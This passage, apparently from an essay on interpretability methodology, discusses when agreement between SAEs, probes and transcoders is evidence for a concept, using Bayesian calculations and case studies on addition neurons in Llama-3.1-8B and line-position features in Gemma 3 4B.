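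After two positive results, the researcher's belief is 0.62 in $H$, 0.36 in the shared artifact and 0.02 in a pair of separate errors. Suppose a further test eliminates the artifact. If $E$ is the earlier evidence and $H'$ the eliminated rival, Schupbach's analysis implies that belief in $H$ rises to at least about

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{1 - P(H' \mid E)} = \frac{0.62}{0.64} \approx 0.97$$

How much we gain by ruling out a rival explanation depends on how plausible it was to begin with and how well it fitted the earlier evidence, so ruling out a far-fetched one gains us little.

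A rival explanation and the hypothesis can both be true, since a layer could represent both French and accented letters. They still compete as explanations, because if accents account for both positive results, those results give no further reason to believe in a direction for French.

Schupbach's account fits experiments better than it fits models. Harris considers several epidemiological models that all predict that an intervention will eradicate a disease. The intervention's real effectiveness cannot explain this agreement by itself, because the predictions come from the models. The explanation also requires that the models be adequate for the question, just as a scale shows a person's weight only if it works. A similar condition applies to transcoders, because a circuit traced through a transcoder is a result about the transcoder, whereas a probe reads the real network's activations.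 Agreement between two transcoders on a circuit supports a claim about the network only if both imitate the network well enough.

### Agreement that should disappear

Schuster and Boge apply robustness to explanations of AI systems, such as saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a network's classification of an image. Two methods with the same goal should give the same explanation of the same network, and their explanations should differ between networks that work differently. If both methods keep giving the same explanation when the network changes, they probably agree for the wrong reasons.

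Existing methods often fail such tests. Schuster and Boge cite a study that compared saliency maps for trained networks with maps for untrained networks of the same design. The maps were very similar, so they could hardly have shown what the trained networks had learned. Other studies compared SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for scoring how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, and found that they rarely agreed.

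For a French probe and a French latent, the untrained copy of the model described earlier provides a test of this kind.

Failing such a test is a clear warning, but nobody knows how much evidence passing one provides. Schuster and Boge say that determining this will require benchmarks where the correct explanation is known.

### When the methods disagree

Arguments from agreement offer little guidance when methods disagree, and *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (Stegenga, 2009) argues that they usually do. Stegenga calls robustness "worse than useless" in such cases and gives the spread of influenza as an example. Clinical experience and the pattern of outbreaks suggested that people catch it through close contact, while mathematical models and an outbreak on a grounded airplane suggested that it travels through the air. The disagreement arose from having several kinds of evidence,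 and there was no agreed way to weigh one kind against another.

Interpretability methods often disagree too. Dense probes detect harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts better than single latents do, and latents that detect a concept well are often bad at steering the model. A researcher who only counted the methods for and against a claim would learn little from either result.

But disagreement can also rule out a rival explanation. Kantamneni and colleagues' "living room" latent matched a probe almost perfectly in English but failed on French translations, which showed that it did not detect the meaning of the phrase. For this to work, researchers should decide beforehand what a disagreement would mean, because afterwards they can always blame a missing latent on the seed, the dictionary size or the training text.

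Stegenga also mentions that scientists often calibrate new techniques against old ones, which makes later agreement less independent. SAEBench does this in its test of feature absorption, where it treats a probe's direction as the ground truth. If developers use such scores to choose SAE designs, the SAEs they release will agree with probes partly because the developers selected for that agreement.

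### Six rivals and three pairs of methods

Suppose two methods both give a positive result for the same concept. The table shows whether their agreement counts against each of six rival explanations, assuming any probe used is dense.

| Rival explanation | SAE and probe | SAE and transcoder | Probe and transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the labels | yes: the SAE trains without labels | yes, if the latents match on unlabelled text | yes: the transcoder trains without labels |
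| A spurious cue in the dataset | rarely: both can detect a simple cue | no: the same texts usually select both latents | rarely: both can detect a simple cue |
| A quirk of sparse training | yes: the probe is not sparse | barely: both are sparse | yes: the probe is not sparse |
| Information that the model does not use | no: both only read activations | partly: the transcoder predicts the MLP's output | partly: the transcoder predicts the MLP's output |
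| A concept that is not a direction | no: both look for one direction | no: both look for one direction | no: both look for one direction |
| A chance match in a large dictionary | only on new examples | only on new examples | only on new examples |

Agreement is most useful for ruling out overfitting. A probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in 200 labelled sentences, but an SAE trained on other text is unlikely to contain a latent for those patterns. Much of this advantage disappears if the researcher uses the same 200 sentences to search the SAE's latents.

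Two entries for a spurious cue are "rarely" instead of "no" because some probes add up dozens of weak cues, and these probes seldom have a matching latent. The latent that merges French with legal text is an example of a quirk of sparse training.

Transcoders are better suited to testing whether the model uses a piece of information, because training does not reward them for representing input information that doesn't affect the MLP's output. But later layers may not use that output.

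The more specific an agreement is, the harder it is to explain by chance. Suppose two unrelated latents each fire on 1,000 of a million tokens. They should both fire on about one token, and even the best match among 100,000 unrelated latents would share only about eight. Real latents are somewhat related, since many depend on the topic of the text, but sharing 800 tokens would still be very hard to explain by chance. Similar AUCs on 200 sentences could much more easily be a coincidence.

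### Controls for the remaining rivals

A researcher can avoid a lucky search by choosing the latent before seeing the labels, for example from its automatic description. Suppose an unrelated latent has a one in 10,000 chance of passing the test. A latent chosen in advance then has a false-positive rate of 0.01%. In a dictionary of 16,384 such latents, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{16{,}384} \approx 0.81$$

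A researcher who chooses a latent by its label may choose the wrong one. In AxBench, latents chosen this way were much worse at detecting concepts than latents chosen with examples. Because of this risk, failing the test is only weak evidence, although passing it is strong evidence.

A second dataset helps if it separates the concept from the rival explanation. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor". If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could be detecting either men or doctors. Adding a few female doctors would help distinguish the two explanations, whereas more data of the same kind would not. Similarly, a few hundred French sentences without accents would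 help distinguish a French detector from an accent detector, but ten thousand more with accents would not.

Repeating the search in a frozen random dictionary, as described earlier, checks for chance matches, and so does comparing a latent with the weights of the MLP's neurons. The weight comparison uses no sentences, so the choice of sentences cannot bias it, although the label can still be wrong.

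None of these controls would reveal that a concept is not a single direction. To detect this, researchers can look at groups of latents that fire together, or move an activation from one value to the next in small steps, as Gupta and colleagues did with the days of the week.

### How much a control adds

Suppose a control catches three-quarters of shared artifacts and passes everything else. For French, the control might be a new set of sentences without accents or parliamentary language. The quarter it misses represents artifacts the researcher did not think of.

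Without the control, the probability of two false positives is 0.2125 if $H$ is false, and the shared artifact accounts for 0.2 of that. The control reduces the artifact's part to 0.05, so the joint likelihood ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.81}{0.05 + 0.0125} \approx 13$$

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Belief in $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| One positive result | 3 | 0.56 |
| Two positive results | 3.8 | 0.62 |
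| One positive result and a passed control | 6 | 0.72 |
| Two positive results and a passed control | 13 | 0.85 |

Adding the second method raises belief by about 6 percentage points, and adding the control raises it by another 23. The control is the better choice for a researcher who can add only one of them, because one method with the control gives a belief of 0.72, while two methods without it give 0.62.

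The second method is also more useful after the control. It then raises belief from 0.72 to 0.85, because it would repeat fewer of the remaining false positives.

If all the methods share the artifact, adding more of them can't raise the likelihood ratio above 1/0.05, or 20, which corresponds to a belief of 0.90. A second control would help only if it caught some of the artifacts that the first one missed.

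In practice, controls also reject some true concepts. If this one wrongly rejected a tenth of the cases without a shared artifact, passing it would still raise belief from 0.62 to 0.84, while failing it would lower belief to 0.19, even though both methods had agreed.

### From activation scores to interventions

Agreement between a probe and a latent cannot show that the model uses what they detect. A result in Guo and colleagues' work explains why. They define the first-order effect of an intervention as

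$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x) \cdot \nabla F(x)\big]$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the change made to the activation $x$ and $\nabla F(x)$ is the gradient of the model's output.

Now take a direction $\zeta$ at right angles to every difference between the activations in the data, and let $x_1$ be one of those activations. Imagine a second network whose later layers compute

$$F'(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1)$$

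The added term is zero for every activation in the data, so both networks give the same outputs there. Any correlation, probe or ranking of latents is therefore the same for both, and so is the agreement between a probe and a latent. But an intervention that moves activations along $\zeta$ can have a completely different effect in the second network, even one with the opposite sign. Because the agreement is the same in both networks, it can't show which one the researcher is studying.

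The argument applies only if the intervention moves activations in a direction along which the data never vary. This was usually true in Guo and colleagues' evaluation, which compared prompts in groups of at most 11. The differences within a group therefore covered at most 10 dimensions, and almost all of a typical steering change lay outside them. A larger and more varied collection of text would leave fewer directions without variation.

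Researchers with access to the weights can calculate the gradient, which made a big difference in practice. Guo and colleagues chose latents with a statistical method that used only activations and outputs. Across four models, the median first-order effect of steering with these latents was 2.8% to 4.6% of what a linear probe implied. For another set of latents, chosen for their large probe coefficients, the gradient predicted the effect of small steering steps almost exactly. The actual effects were typically less than 1% of what the probe predicted.

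The probe's predictions can be wrong for three reasons. The output may respond nonlinearly, which a straight line fitted across prompts would miss. The probe's estimate for one latent may include the effects of other things that change with it. Finally, the intervention may happen to be largest where the model is most sensitive, if its size varies between prompts, as it does when researchers remove a latent.

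The gradient has limits too. Guo and colleagues also steered with five times a latent's largest observed activation, and for most latents the effect differed from the gradient-based prediction by more than half the predicted size.

The choice of score also affected which latents Guo and colleagues selected. They chose up to ten latents per task and removed them on new prompts. For every model and task, removing latents chosen by gradient changed the output more than removing those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. But a large effect does not prove that a latent represents the concept, because removing something the model needs for every answer would also have a large effect. Guo and colleagues still recommend activation scores for finding candidates. Agreement between methods can also be used to find them, as long as an intervention follows.

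### Addition in Llama-3.1-8B

Several kinds of evidence support one account of how a language model adds. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht et al., 2026) traces addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, 0.2% of that layer's neurons. The neurons respond periodically to the sum, so one with a period of 10 responds similarly to sums of 7, 17 and 27. The model also uses many of them for weekdays and months. The neurons with the longest period, 100, matter only for ordinary addition, which makes sense because sums of weekdays and months are small.

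The researchers changed the neurons while the model completed sentences of the form "So if right now it is 8:00, in 6 hours it will be", with various numbers.

| Change at layer 18 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.3% |
| Set every neuron except the 28 to zero | 78.8% |
| Set the 28 to zero | 48.4% |
| Reverse the signs of the 28 | 16.7% |

Switching off the other 99.8% of the layer did much less harm than switching off these 28 neurons, which counts against the explanation that any large change damages the model. Reversing the neurons' signs did more harm than silencing them, which suggests that later layers use a specific signal from them. The model still got almost half of the answers right without them, so it must have other ways to add. Results on other prompts were less clear. On one about the time of a flight, accuracy fell from 39.5% to 20.3% when only the 28 neurons were left on,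 and to 23.0% when they were switched off.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then looked for the same neurons in three public transcoders. The 28 neurons write into a small subspace, and most of the transcoder latents that write there are copies of them. These copies respond to pairs of numbers much as the neurons do, and they are the only latents in the subspace with strong effects. Removing their contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

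Each kind of evidence counts against a different rival explanation. The neurons belong to the network itself, so they cannot be a quirk of sparse training or a chance direction in a learned dictionary. The transcoders were trained without labels for addition, so they could not have overfit to such labels. The interventions show that the model uses the information. But all of this evidence concerns the same layer, and Shabalin and Piotrowski searched a subspace that Feucht and colleagues had already identified, so a mistake in identifying it could have affected both studies.

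The transcoders are the weakest evidence for the case because they copy most neurons. In transcoders of different sizes for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, between 78% and 93% of neurons had at least one latent with a similar output direction. If a transcoder copies 90% of neurons regardless of what the neurons do, finding a copy of an addition neuron multiplies the odds in favor of the case by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The small effect of the less closely aligned latents is more informative, because a transcoder could have represented addition in some other way.

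### Counting characters in a line

The evidence for line breaks is similar but weaker. Researchers at Anthropic had found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to particular positions in a line of text and help the model predict when the line will end. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such features in Gemma 3 4B, using passages from *Pride and Prejudice* with lines of 30 to 80 characters. For each transcoder latent and neuron, they plotted average activity against position in the line. They matched each latent to a neuron by its weights before comparing their curves, so similar curves were a second piece of evidence for the match.

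At layer 20, seven of the eight latents with the cleanest peaks had a neuron that peaked at the same position. Most of the seven also closely matched their neuron's weights, but one matched only in its curve. Under a looser definition of a peak, the transcoders had 142 latents with peaks across all layers, and only 27 of them were copies of neurons.

These matches are evidence against the agreement being due to chance or a quirk of one training run. They are weaker evidence that the model relies on these units, because removing neurons in the middle layers only slightly reduced its accuracy on line breaks. They also don't show that each position has its own direction. In those layers, the average activations for successive positions form a smooth spiral, so a latent that peaks at 40 characters may cover just one stretch of the curve.

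The eighth latent shows why the check against the weights matters. Its curve was broad, and 462 neurons had curves that correlated with it at more than 0.7, but none had matching weights.
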